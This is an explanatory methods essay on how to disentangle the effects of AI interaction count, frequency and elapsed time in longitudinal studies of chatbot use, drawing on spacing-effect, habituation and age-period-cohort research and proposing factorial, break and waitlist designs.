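# Separating the number of interactions from elapsed time in studies of AI use

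## How does the number of AI interactions differ from elapsed time, and can each be varied alone?

As people keep using an AI system, they get better at it or tire of it, some rely on it more, and some come to see it as a friend. Researchers who follow users for weeks or months usually describe these changes as happening "over time", but the number of conversations and the number of days increase together. If the conversations cause a change, it would appear sooner in someone who had them faster, but not if the change comes from the passing of days. The difference matters for predicting what happens to people who use AI at a different pace from a study's participants, and for deciding how long a study must run.

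The problem is easiest to see in a study that schedules one session a day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it warm and companionable for some participants and cool and formal for others. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cool ones in the first session and 4 points higher in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19.

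Participants had one session each weekday, so session 20 was also weekday 20. The fall of 0.17 points per session is therefore also a fall of 0.17 points per weekday, and no analysis of these ratings can separate the effect of twenty conversations on the warm model's appeal from the effect of four weeks. Kirk and colleagues label the predictor "time (daily session)", which is accurate and fits both readings. For feelings that participants rated only on Fridays, the label changes to weeks. Sadness that the week's conversations were over rose by 1.92 points per week, or per five sessions. This overlap doesn't affect the trial's main comparison, between warm and cool models, because participants were assigned to them at random.

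Everyday wording doesn't separate experience from elapsed time. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in the research workshop proposal *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that people's knowledge and behaviour shift "as they gain experience over time". That statement is true whether experience, elapsed time or both caused the shift.

### The quantities and their names

An *interaction* is one unit of AI use as a study counts it: a message, a conversation or a session. A *session* is one uninterrupted period of use. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluating the long-run effects of chatbots, uses the same definition. The *interaction count*, N, is the number of sessions a person has had. *Elapsed time*, T, is the calendar time from the first session to the last. The *spacing* is the gap between one session and the next,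 and the *frequency*, F, is the number of sessions per unit of time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a participant who missed no sessions had an N of 20 and a T of 25 days, from the Monday of the first week to the Friday of the fourth. The spacing was one day within the week and three days across each weekend.

The *test delay* is the time between the last session and the measurement of the outcome, so it falls outside T. Research on learning has long treated it separately. According to *Judging the credibility of websites*, a classroom trial, psychologists usually call spacing the "inter-study interval" and test delay the "retention interval". On a *massed* schedule, learners repeat the material in back-to-back blocks, and on a *spaced* schedule they do the same blocks with gaps in between. These terms are relative, so a study has to state the length of the gap. *The Distributed Practice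 Effect on Classroom Learning* points out that schools usually teach a unit intensively over a few days rather than in one long sitting, so the massed condition used in laboratories has no close match in most classrooms.

*Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains* reports a vocabulary experiment in which the best gap between study rounds depended on the test delay. At the end of the learning period, short gaps clearly beat longer ones. One day later, gaps of 7 minutes, 20 minutes and 12 hours gave roughly equal scores. After one week and after four weeks, the 12-hour gap was well ahead of all the others. A researcher who tested only on the final day of learning would have recommended short gaps, even though they were worse for remembering the words weeks later.

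The same care applies to AI studies. Alongside the daily trial, Kirk and colleagues ran another in which people had a single session and filled in a follow-up survey five weeks later. The daily users answered the corresponding questions right after their last conversation. Between these groups the count differs, 1 against 20, but the test delay differs too, five weeks against nothing. (The researchers also did not assign people to the two trials at random, and they say that this rules out a causal reading of the comparison.)

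### The unit can change the answer

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some by text and some by voice. The groups had the same number of assigned sessions, but text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of a lively voice version averaged 6.16, about 40 percent more. Counting messages might rank the groups differently again, because a person typing may put several questions into one message while a person speaking asks them one at a time. For that reason, the researchers measured use in minutes. With daily minutes held equal, voice users ended the month slightly less lonely than text users. Holding messages equal instead would match different people with one another, so the result might not hold.

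*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on the same trial, counts 31,857 conversations, or about 32 per person in 28 days. Participants could also use their accounts outside the daily task, so the number of conversations did not equal the number of days, even with a strict daily schedule. Both reports used automatic classifiers to flag emotional cues in what people and the model wrote, but Phang and colleagues give the share of conversations with a flag, while Fang and colleagues give the share of messages. If someone's only conversation has 100 messages and one of them is affectionate, the share is 1 percent by message and 100 percent by conversation. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their method inflates the figures for long conversations and add an analysis to correct for it.

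How risky a pattern looks can depend on the unit used to measure it. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who shows signs of mental health trouble ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it may point to something more serious. The two cases involve about the same number of signs and amount of text, but the first takes one session and the second takes ten sessions over nine weeks. A safety monitor that counts only text would treat both users alike.

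Speech therapists have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers have. *Maximising the benefits of intervention research for children and young people* uses the definitions of Warren, Fey and Yoder, in which *dose* is the number of teaching episodes in one session, *dose frequency* is the number of sessions per unit of time, and *total intervention duration* is the whole period of treatment. In the worked example of *Defining the Level of Need and Total Intervention Time*, a Finnish guideline, 45 minutes once a week for ten weeks adds up to 900 teaching episodes or 450 minutes. A therapist who works faster increases the number of episodes without changing the number of minutes.

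*Self‐Supervised App‐Based Speech Training for Children With Speech Sound Disorder* followed four children who practised with an app, and which of two boys practised more depends on whether exercises are counted per session or in total. Benjamin did the most per session, averaging 54.9 exercises to Carl's 49.2. But Carl practised every day and finished with 738 exercises to Benjamin's 604. Dividing each total by the average per session gives about 15 sessions for Carl and 11 for Benjamin.

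"Duration" has several meanings in this literature. Fang and colleagues use it for minutes per day, Phang and colleagues use it in a chart for minutes over the whole study, and speech therapists use it for weeks of treatment. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card for documenting evaluations of AI systems with human users. The card's one item on duration covers ten minutes per poem, a one-hour usability study, a "3-days session" and a six-month deployment, so the same item records both the length of a task (the ten minutes) and the length of a study (the six months). The card has no item for the number of sessions.

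This mix-up can make results seem to conflict when they may be compatible. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more minutes per day with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study. But daily minutes equal average session length times sessions per day, so a person can reach a high daily total through many short sessions. The studies also differ in sample and design, so the difference in units may explain only part of the difference in results.

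Schedules from chatbot research show that the number of interactions and elapsed time are only loosely related. The literature review in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment with seven five-minute conversations and a study that encouraged people to use a general chatbot socially for at least ten minutes every day.

| Schedule | Sessions | Minutes requested | Calendar period |
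|---|---|---|---|
| Seven short conversations | 7 | 35 | 3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 | 100 to 200 | 4 weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 | at least 140 | 4 weeks |
| Daily social use | 35, at one a day | at least 350 | 5 weeks |

The last schedule covers less than twice the calendar time of the first but has five times the sessions and ten times the minutes. A reader who knows only that all four studies lasted "several weeks" therefore knows very little about how much AI use they involved.

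### Why only two of the three can be set

Count, frequency and elapsed time obey an identity:

N = F × T

Five sessions a week for four weeks make 20 sessions. For evenly spaced sessions the gap gives a second formula,

T = (N − 1) × gap

because 20 sessions have 19 gaps between them. The formulas differ slightly in how they treat the ends. Ten weekly sessions take up ten weeks in a therapist's diary, yet only nine weeks separate the first from the last. If F means N divided by T, the identity is exact. If F means "one a week", it is off by one session, an error that matters for a series of three and hardly at all for a series of fifty.

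The number of sessions and the period they cover together determine their frequency, so 20 sessions over ten weeks means two sessions a week. Any two different schedules therefore differ in at least two of these three quantities. Spreading the same number of sessions over a longer period lowers the frequency, and adding sessions within a fixed period raises it. Adding sessions at the same frequency lengthens the period, as happens to each participant in a one-a-day study as the days go by.

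Experiments on learning have used the fixed-count comparison since Hermann Ebbinghaus described the spacing effect in 1885. *Molecular Determinants of the Spacing Effect* explains that spaced and massed training contain an equal number of trials and differ in the rest periods. Suppose an AI experiment found that 20 sessions spread over 20 weeks changed people less than 20 sessions in four weeks. One reader could attribute that to elapsed time and another to frequency. Because both groups had 20 sessions, these are two descriptions of the same manipulation, and researchers would have to test other counts to tell the explanations apart.

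Any two of the quantities in the identity yield the third, so a paper must state at least two. *Efficacy, model of delivery, intensity and targets of pragmatic interventions for children*, a review of language therapy, found two studies that neither stated the number of sessions nor gave enough detail to work it out. Multiplying all the quantities into a single total also loses information about how sessions were spread over time. *Exercise intervention improves the modified Barthel index, Berg balance scale*, a meta-analysis of exercise after stroke, defines total dose as minutes per session × sessions per week × weeks. Half an hour five times a week for four weeks comes to 600 minutes, and so does half an hour twice a week for ten weeks. An analysis based on that total assumes, without testing it, that timing makes no difference.

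### Why a regression cannot separate all three

Records of ordinary AI use contain people with many different counts, frequencies and histories, and it is tempting to enter all three into a regression and let the data decide. Taking logarithms shows why this fails. The identity becomes log N = log F + log T, and the regression is

Y = a + b₁ log N + b₂ log T + b₃ log F

Since log N − log T − log F is zero for every person, an analyst can add any multiple s of it to the model without changing any prediction. The coefficients b₁ + s, b₂ − s and b₃ − s therefore fit exactly as well as b₁, b₂ and b₃. For example, coefficients of 2, 0 and 0 look like an effect of count alone, but setting s = −2 turns them into 0, 2 and 2, which look like an effect of time and frequency alone. More data can't show which set is right, because both give the same prediction for every possible person.

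Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. A person's birth year equals the current year minus their age, so nobody can vary the three separately. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) derives the same kind of shift, in which the slopes for age and birth cohort rise by s, the slope for period falls by s, and the fit does not change. In an example from *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), only eight of the nine columns in the table of predictors are independent, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Analysts can get a single solution by adding a constraint, such as setting two coefficients to zero. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) warns that such constraints change the coefficients and should be based on theory. The problem affects only the linear part of each effect, because the data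 do determine the curvature.

Without logarithms, software can estimate separate coefficients for count, time and frequency, because F = N/T is not a weighted sum of N and T. The coefficient on frequency then describes a nonlinearity in the joint relationship between the outcome, N and T. It cannot describe the effect of changing frequency while count and time stay fixed, because fixing them also fixes frequency. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) makes a parallel argument about birth cohorts. Rewritten in terms of age and period, a cohort effect becomes age terms, period terms and an interaction between them, and the paper concludes that the older model's main error is the conceptual one of assuming three independent effects. Frequency should likewise be treated as a combination of count and time, and it does not need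 its own coefficient.

With frequency left out, a regression can separate the number of interactions from elapsed time if people differ in pace, but whatever makes them differ may also affect the outcome. Kirk and colleagues allowed participants to miss one session a week, and 78.6 percent completed every session. The rest had fewer sessions in the same four weeks, but they may have skipped some because they were bored, busy or unwell, any of which could affect their ratings directly. Only randomly assigning the pace removes this problem, for instance by assigning each person one of two session counts and one of two lengths of time.

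### Three shapes of effect

With session length and test delay held constant, the outcome is a function of the remaining two quantities:

Y = f(N, T)

In a study with one session a day, the number of sessions and the elapsed time increase together. The study therefore provides no data on outcomes for other combinations, such as many sessions in a few days or a few sessions spread over many days.

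A *count-driven* effect depends only on the number of sessions, N, regardless of their timing, so f(N, T) = g(N). A *time-driven* effect depends only on elapsed time, T, so f(N, T) = h(T). A *mixed* effect depends on both.

The ratings from the daily trial are consistent with a decline driven by session count, elapsed time, or both. The warm model lost about 3.2 points of appeal between the first session and the twentieth (19 steps of 0.17). If session count drove the loss, the rate was 0.17 points per session; if elapsed time did, it was about 0.13 points per calendar day. If both did, the loss could be split between them in any proportion. The count-driven and time-driven explanations give different predictions for other schedules. If the 20 sessions were packed into four days, the first would still predict a loss of 3.2 points, but the second would predict about 0.4. If the sessions were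 weekly, the predictions would be 3.2 and 17 points. These predictions extend a straight line too far beyond the data to be trusted, but the size of the disagreement is a fair measure of what the study leaves open.

People change over time whether or not they use AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that over months a user's goals shift with age and circumstances. The effect of AI use is therefore the difference f(N, T) − f(0, T) between users and comparable people who had no sessions over the same period. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants had one chatbot session a day for seven days and felt less lonely after each one. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, and the chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on only four of the seven days. The paper suggests that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring.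 If so, the control group's decline does not isolate the effect of elapsed time, because its number of check-ins also rose by one each day.

The best-documented mixed effect is in memory. According to *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning*, widening the gaps between a fixed number of repetitions improves recall up to a point and then worsens it, and the best gap gets longer as the test delay grows. An effect of count alone, g(N), would not change while the number of repetitions stayed fixed. An effect of time alone, h(T), could rise and fall, but it would make recall the same however many times people repeated the material, and repetition improves recall. A pure effect of frequency, where the outcome depends only on the ratio N/T, is also a mixed effect.

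The pattern of change depends on the outcome measured rather than the technology, so one group of users can show several patterns. Engagement with the warm model declined, while ratings of its helpfulness stayed level all month. Whether participants saw it as a tool or a friend had settled by the first weekly questionnaire, after five sessions or five days.

If an outcome depends on the number of interactions, researchers could use *compression*, which means running the sessions of a long period in a shorter one and treating the result as valid for the long period. For example, a year of weekly conversations is 52 sessions, which would take 13 days at four a day. If the outcome depends on elapsed time, adding more sessions per day doesn't make the effect appear sooner, so the study must last as long as the effect takes. If the outcome depends on both, a compressed study still produces a result,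 but the measured effect may be the wrong size or even in the wrong direction. This happened with the vocabulary learners who studied at short gaps, who did best on the last day of study but had fallen behind a week later.

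## Which designs hold the number of interactions fixed and vary their timing?

Researchers can separate the effect of sessions from the effect of days by assigning each person a pace for the sessions. Psychologists worked out how to do this decades ago, in studies of forgetting over seconds. People forget a string of random digits almost as soon as they hear it. In the early 1960s, some psychologists thought the memory of each digit fades with time, and others thought later digits displace it. When a list is read at a steady speed, the number of later digits increases in step with the time elapsed, so both explanations predict the same forgetting.

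Waugh and Norman (1965), in *Primary Memory*, separated the number of intervening items from elapsed time by changing the reading speed. Four Harvard undergraduates listened to lists of 16 digits, read at either one or four digits a second. The last digit, marked by a high tone, had appeared once before in the list, and the listener had to write down the digit that had followed it the first time. When three digits came after that target, it was three seconds old at the end of a slow list and three-quarters of a second old at the end of a fast one. When twelve digits came after it, it was twelve seconds old at the end of a slow list and three seconds old at the end of a fast one.

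If memories fade with time, a digit followed by three others in a slow list should be as hard to recall as one followed by twelve in a fast list, because both are three seconds old. If later digits displace earlier ones, recall should depend on how many digits follow and be the same at both speeds. Recall fell steeply as more digits followed, to about 7 percent after twelve, while the difference between the speeds was small and not statistically reliable. Waugh and Norman concluded that later digits caused most of the forgetting. They proposed that immediate memory holds a certain number of events, however long those take, rather than covering a fixed period of time, as William James had believed.

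Four listeners are too few to rule out a modest effect of speed. FORRT's *Primary memory*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two repeats of the experiment and records both outcomes as mixed. In the repeat by Poitras and colleagues (2020), recall was again better when fewer digits followed the target, but when few digits followed, people did best at the slow speed. If memories simply faded with time, they would have done worse at that speed, because a slow list leaves more time to forget. The slow speed may have helped by giving listeners longer to take in each digit. The other repeat, Himi and Ferdous's *Decay or interference accounts of forgetting*, tested 34 undergraduates in Bangladesh at a slow and a fast pace. Changing the pace of a series always changes what people can do in the gaps, which also complicates every design for AI sessions.

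### The same sessions in less time

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to a massed arm (say, 20 sessions in 5 days) or a spaced arm (20 sessions in 20 days) and compare the average outcomes. If only the number of sessions matters, the averages should be the same.

A difference between the two arms shows that timing matters, but it could come from the longer period, the lower frequency or the wider gaps. The design also can't measure how much each session contributes to the outcome, because everyone has 20 sessions. If both arms score the same, the outcome may depend on the number of sessions, or AI use may not affect it at all.

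Comparing two schedules also tells us little about the schedules between them. Salafia, Mis and colleagues (1973), in *Conditioning of the nictitating membrane response of the rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus)*, trained rabbits to close their third eyelid in response to a signal, with eight different gaps between trials, from 5 to 120 seconds. Performance improved rapidly as the gap grew, then levelled off while the gaps were still fairly short. Comparing only two gaps from the level part would have shown no effect of spacing, while comparing only the shortest and longest might have led readers to assume that performance improved steadily between them. Nobody knows how performance changes with spacing in AI use, so testing three or four schedules is much more informative than testing two.

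### Crossing count with duration

Researchers have to vary both the number of sessions and the number of days to learn what each contributes. In a *factorial* design, they assign each person a number of sessions and, independently, a length of time in which to have them.

Suppose a study measures how well people get useful answers from an AI system, on a scale where beginners score zero. The researchers assign each person to 5 or 20 sessions over 5 or 20 days, counting the first and last day, which makes four groups. Two groups have one session a day (5 sessions in 5 days and 20 in 20). The third has four sessions a day for 5 days, and the fourth has 5 sessions over 20 days, or roughly one every 5 days. The table shows the final score each group would have under four explanations of the improvement.

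| What raises the score | 5 sessions in 5 days | 20 sessions in 5 days | 5 sessions in 20 days | 20 sessions in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per session | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 per day | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 per session plus 0.25 per day | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 × √(sessions × days) | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A study with daily sessions provides only the first and last columns of scores, which are identical under all four accounts. The accounts differ only in the middle columns, which represent schedules that few people would follow without being told to.

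To find the average effect of the extra sessions, researchers subtract the mean of the two 5-session groups from the mean of the two 20-session groups. The difference is 7.5 points if only sessions affect the score and zero if only days do. The same subtraction for days gives zero in the first case and 7.5 points in the second. In the third and fourth rows, where both matter, sessions and days each add 3.75 points on average, so researchers can tell these rows apart only by the *interaction*, the extent to which the effect of sessions depends on the number of days. In the third row, 15 extra sessions add 3.75 points whether people have 5 days or 20. In the fourth, they add 2.5 points over 5 days and 5 points over 20, which could happen if people needed time between sessions to absorb what they had learned.

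The factorial design also detects an effect that daily studies miss. Suppose tiredness with the AI depends only on the number of sessions per day. Both daily groups would be equally tired, so a daily study would show no change in tiredness with use. The group with four sessions a day would be much more tired than the daily groups, and the group with one session every few days would be much less tired.

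With only two values of each quantity, the design can only fit a straight line between them. If a skill stops improving after the fifth session, the study will show no effect of sessions, even though the first five produced all the improvement. Adding a middle value of 10 sessions and 10 days would show part of the curve, but it would increase the number of groups from four to nine and so require more participants.

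### Breaks and clusters

A break design tests the effect of a pause rather than the overall pace. For example, everyone has 20 sessions, and a randomly chosen group pauses for two weeks after the tenth. The main comparison is between the two groups at session 11, which follows the pause for one group and the usual interval for the other. Comparing sessions 10 and 11 within the break group alone would be weaker evidence, because the outcome might have changed between those sessions even without a pause. Comparing the groups again at session 20 shows whether any difference lasted.

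Research on *habituation*, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, gives a reason to keep measuring after the break. For example, a cat turns its head less and less as a bell keeps ringing. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, by Davis and Egger, lists regularities that Thompson and Spencer compiled in 1966 from many species. The response tends to recover when the stimulus stops for a time, but it weakens faster than before if the series starts again. An AI study that measured only the first session after a break might find people's interest restored and miss that it then wore off in half as many sessions. Interest in AI may not follow this pattern, and testing whether it does requires measuring several sessions after the break.

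The break arm also finishes two weeks later than the other arm, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the pause or the extra time made the difference. A third arm that spreads the same 20 sessions evenly over the longer period can help. It has the same number of sessions and the same duration as the break arm, and differs only in how the sessions are arranged.

Researchers can also use that comparison by itself to test evenly spaced sessions against clustered ones. With 20 sessions in 20 days, one arm might have one session every day and the other might have five on each of the first two and last two days. Both arms have the same number of sessions, period and average frequency. The average gap is also the same, because in both arms 19 gaps fill the time from the first session to the last. If the arms' outcomes differ, neither the number of sessions nor the length of the period can explain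 the difference. Salafia and colleagues studied the regularity of the gaps in their rabbit experiments as well as their length, since two series can have the same average gap and feel quite different.

Researchers need to place the clusters carefully, because people may do better simply when their experience is more recent. Most of that experience is almost three weeks old by the end if nearly all the sessions fall in the first two days, but fresh if they fall in the last two. Clusters of equal size at each end partly avoid this problem, because the average session then falls midway through the period, as it does with daily sessions. Researchers still can't tell from this design whether a difference comes from the crowded days or from the 16 empty days between them. To separate those effects, they would have to vary the size of the clusters and the length of the pause independently, in another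 factorial design.

### The same minutes in long or short sessions

A study that measures use in minutes can hold the total fixed and vary how it is divided into sessions. For example, over 20 days, one arm could have five 20-minute sessions and the other twenty 5-minute sessions, so that each participant spends 100 minutes with the AI. The researchers randomly assign participants to the arms and compare outcomes at the end.

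If the short sessions work better, the reason could be that people began a conversation twenty times, or that each conversation ended before they could get tired. When total minutes are fixed, more sessions always means shorter ones, so the design can't separate these explanations. An equal result is also ambiguous. The outcome could depend on total minutes however people divide them, or on neither the total nor the division. An additional arm with 200 total minutes would distinguish these possibilities, because its outcome should differ if total minutes matter.

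In *How Often Should I Meditate?*, Riordan, Simonsson and Goldberg (2022) randomly assigned 351 distressed undergraduates to massed or distributed practice in a two-week programme on a meditation app, holding the total amount of practice constant. They report that the schedules were equally effective, so a student with a fixed amount of time to meditate over two weeks can arrange the practice to suit the week. Because everyone had the same two-week programme, the study doesn't show whether the same practice would work as well in three days or over three months.

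Twenty minutes into an AI conversation, the system can still use what the person said at the beginning. Someone who starts a new conversation every five minutes has to explain the situation again, unless the system keeps a memory between conversations. Researchers comparing session lengths therefore have to decide whether this continuity is part of what they are testing.

### People who only wait

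Every design so far compares people who use AI with other people who use it. To find out what would have happened without AI, researchers need to randomly assign some participants to a group that has no sessions until the study is over. This group takes the same tests on the same dates as the AI users, and researchers compare the two groups on each date.

In the invented study, a rise of 0.5 per day in the score could have two explanations. Everybody may improve at that rate because tips for using AI circulate among friends and in the news. The waiters would then score 2.5 on day 5 and 10 on day 20, the same as the users, and the sessions would have contributed nothing. Alternatively, the first session may start an improvement that continues by itself, in which case the waiters would stay at zero. Both explanations predict the same scores in all four groups of the factorial, so the factorial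 cannot distinguish them without the waiters.

The second possibility needs an explanation of what happens during the days. Writing about forgetting, Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) argue that the passage of time can't cause anything by itself, so a theory of fading memories needs a specific process that progresses as time passes. In AI use, that process might be thinking over an earlier conversation, trying out some advice or telling a friend about it. Once researchers have identified the process, they can measure it or vary it while keeping the schedule the same. For example, they could ask half of each arm to try the AI's advice before the next session and the other half to wait.

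The comparison between users and waiters is more confounded than the comparison between schedules. Besides the sessions, users get a routine, reminders and the feeling that someone is interested in them. Waiters get none of this, and some will be disappointed to have been assigned no sessions. A difference between the two groups therefore combines the effect of the AI with the effects of everything else about taking part. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers need another group that does something similar without AI on the same schedule, such as writing in a journal for the same number of minutes. All groups should also take the same number of tests, because people can get better at a test by taking it.

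### When to test

The massed group finishes earlier, which is a problem whenever an outcome can change after the last session. Of the two groups with 20 sessions, the massed group finishes on day 5 and the spaced group on day 20. If the researchers test everyone seven days after their last session, the massed group takes the test on day 12 and the spaced group on day 27. The spaced group has had 15 more days in which other events could affect the outcome. If the researchers test everyone on day 27 instead, the massed group has gone 22 days without a session and the spaced group only seven.

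When the series of sessions takes longer in one arm than in the other, no choice of test date can match the arms on both the test delay and the time since the first session. The time since the first session is the elapsed time of the series plus the test delay, so if the test delay is the same in both arms, the time since the first session must differ. Researchers who pick one test date have to accept a mismatch in one of the two, and that mismatch alone can produce a difference between the arms.

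Researchers can solve this by using both test dates. Before the study starts, they randomly split the massed arm in half. They test one half on day 12 and the other half on day 27, along with the spaced arm. The table shows the scores predicted under two of the possible accounts. In the first, each session adds 0.5 points, and the gain fades by 0.1 points a day after the last session. In the second, the score rises 0.5 points a day from the start of the study, whether or not there are more sessions.

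| | Massed arm, tested on day 12 | Massed arm, tested on day 27 | Spaced arm, tested on day 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days since last session | 7 | 22 | 7 |
| 0.5 per session, then fading | 9.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 per day | 6 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

Testing half of the massed arm after the same delay as the spaced arm, and the other half on the same date, shows whether sessions or days drive the score. If sessions drive it and the gain fades, the spaced arm matches the same-delay half and beats the same-date half. A study that tested only on day 27 would then report a 1.5-point benefit of spacing that came entirely from the shorter delay. If days drive the score, the spaced arm matches the same-date half and beats the same-delay half. A study that tested only after seven days would then report a 7.5-point benefit of spacing, although people with no spacing reach the same score by the same date.

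Comparing the two halves of the massed arm also shows what 15 further days without sessions did, because both halves had identical sessions. Using separate halves means each person takes the final test only once. If the whole arm were tested twice, the first test could change the results of the second. A test of AI skills gives people more practice, and a questionnaire about reliance may prompt them to notice their reliance.

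Each comparison is now less precise because it uses only half of the massed arm. Researchers can make that arm larger to compensate. They could also delay its start until day 16, so that both arms finish on day 20 and take the test on day 27. The arms would then have the same test delay and calendar date of testing, but the first session would be 11 days before the test in the massed arm and 26 days before it in the spaced arm.

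### Testing everyone on a common schedule

Many AI studies collect ratings after every session. When the arms have different schedules, the time since the previous session also differs, and this can affect a rating directly. A person may rate their fourth conversation of the day poorly because the third ended an hour ago, but might rate it higher after a week's break. Comparing the twentieth rating in each arm would therefore mix the effect of the whole series with the effect of the most recent gap.

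Michael Davis showed in 1970 that ranking schedules by responses during a series of stimuli can mislead. He studied the startle reflex of rats, which weakens when a sudden noise repeats. As Davis and Egger explain, an animal generally responds less the sooner a stimulus follows the one before it. Startle therefore falls quickly when the noises come close together, and researchers had taken this to mean that short gaps produce more habituation. Davis exposed rats to different gaps, then tested them all with the same gap. In that test, the rats with a history of long gaps showed the greater reduction in startle, the reverse of the ranking during the series.

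Davis and Wagner found the same kind of reversal for loudness in 1968. During a series, rats keep responding longer to loud noises than to soft ones, so soft noises seem to produce more habituation. When all the rats later hear noises of the same loudness, those that had heard the loud noises show the greater change. Davis and Egger conclude more generally that a drop in responding is different from the learning behind it, and that researchers had used "habituation" for both.

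Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, use a mathematical model to show how the time between stimuli can affect habituation. In the model, the memory of a stimulus consists of many elements, and a new stimulus can activate only those that are at rest. Once activated, elements enter a state in which they can't respond again, and they return to rest slowly. In one simulation, a stimulus that came 32 time steps after the first produced a peak about half as high, and nearly all the elements took around 250 steps to return to rest. A short gap therefore lowers the response only until the elements have rested. The model attributes lasting habituation to a separate process, in which the animal learns to expect the stimulus in a particular place. In simulations comparing gaps of 8 and 32 steps, the shorter gap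 produced a larger drop within each session and a larger recovery by the next one. Because the simulations were built to reproduce known regularities, they show that the explanation can account for these patterns, but not that it is correct.

Davis's result has held up well in other animals, though it isn't universal. *Habituation of the Light-Startle Response of Orange Head Cockroaches (Eublaberus posticus)* cites similar findings in nematodes, sea hares, crabs, rodents and humans, but its own cockroaches showed no clear retention of habituation. In rats that shake their heads in response to a stimulus, Askew (1969), in *Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Intertrial Interval on Habituation*, found that the gap changed how far the response fell during the series but not how much of the fall remained 30 minutes later. A common test is needed as long as the ranking of gaps during a series can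 differ from the ranking after it, even if long gaps don't always do better.

In an AI study, the researchers could leave the same gap in every arm after the last scheduled session, for instance seven days. Everyone would then have three test sessions on consecutive days, with the same tasks, model and session length. Researchers need this common test to learn what the 20 conversations did to people. Ratings collected during the original schedule are still useful, for example to a company that wants to know how people feel while having four conversations a day.

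Giving every arm the same test has its own weakness, because the change of schedule may affect people. In *Timing of the Acoustic Startle Response in Mice*, Sasaki, Wetsel and colleagues (2001) presented a startling noise to mice every 10 seconds for 100 trials, then switched to a gap of either 5 or 15 seconds. The switch briefly restored the startle, which suggests that the mice had learned when to expect the noise. In an AI study, a shared test with daily sessions would continue the routine of an arm that had daily sessions and interrupt everyone else's. Researchers can choose a test gap that is new to every arm, or hold several test sessions and check whether the difference persists after the first. A more demanding option is to split each arm at random between two test gaps, which would show whether the ranking of the schedules depends on the test gap.

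### Keeping the number fixed

All these comparisons assume that people have only the sessions they were assigned. Waugh and Norman faced the same problem with lists of digits, because a listener who silently repeats a digit adds presentations that nobody counts, and a slow list leaves more time to do it. They thought a motivated person would rehearse unless told not to, so they told listeners to think only of the latest digit and reminded them throughout the experiment. In AI studies, the uncounted interactions are sessions that run over, extra logins and conversations with other systems. Long gaps between sessions leave more time for all three.

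Software can handle the first two. A *session cap* ends the conversation after a set number of minutes or messages, which makes the assigned length a maximum as well as a minimum. The cap has to use the same unit as the study. The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues set only a minimum. A *lockout* keeps the system closed until the next session is due, which prevents people in the spaced arm from starting sessions early. It can also make them impatient or build anticipation, so its effects are part of the schedule's effects, and researchers should report it as part of the design.

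Lockouts don't stop people from missing sessions. Researchers need a rule for this before the study begins, such as allowing a missed session to be made up later the same day but never on another day. Without one, people catch up in bursts and turn a spaced schedule into a clustered one. Technical faults also affect the study arms unequally. Long and colleagues list bug fixes among the difficulties of long studies. A fault that closes the system for a day removes four sessions from someone with 20 sessions in 5 days, but only one from someone with 20 in 20 days. The main analysis should still compare people by the schedule they were randomly assigned, because those who keep to a demanding schedule may differ from those who don't.

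The content of the sessions has to match too. If session 7 is about planning a budget in one arm, it should be in the other, with the same instructions and level of difficulty. This is easy for training exercises but hard for companionship. People who talk freely 20 times in 5 days will talk about one week of their lives, perhaps repeating themselves, while people who talk 20 times in 20 days have nearly three weeks of events to discuss. Assigning topics removes that difference, but having new events to discuss may be a large part of how spacing affects real conversations. A study could assign topics to half of each arm, leave the rest free, and test whether the schedule has the same effect in both halves.

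The memory setting determines whether the AI changes during the series as well as the person. With memory on, the system at session 20 may have stored a great deal of information about the user from the previous 19, so any effect of the number of sessions combines the user's experience with the system's growing information about the user. With memory off, every conversation starts from the same point, which isolates changes in the user but makes the system less like many of those that people use at home. Long and colleagues raise the general question of how to study people and AI agents that both change over time. Studies that compare schedules should at least use the same memory setting in every arm. Researchers should also check whether the system has access to the date. If it does, it may mention a long absence when greeting one person but not another, and the content of the conversations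 would then differ between arms.

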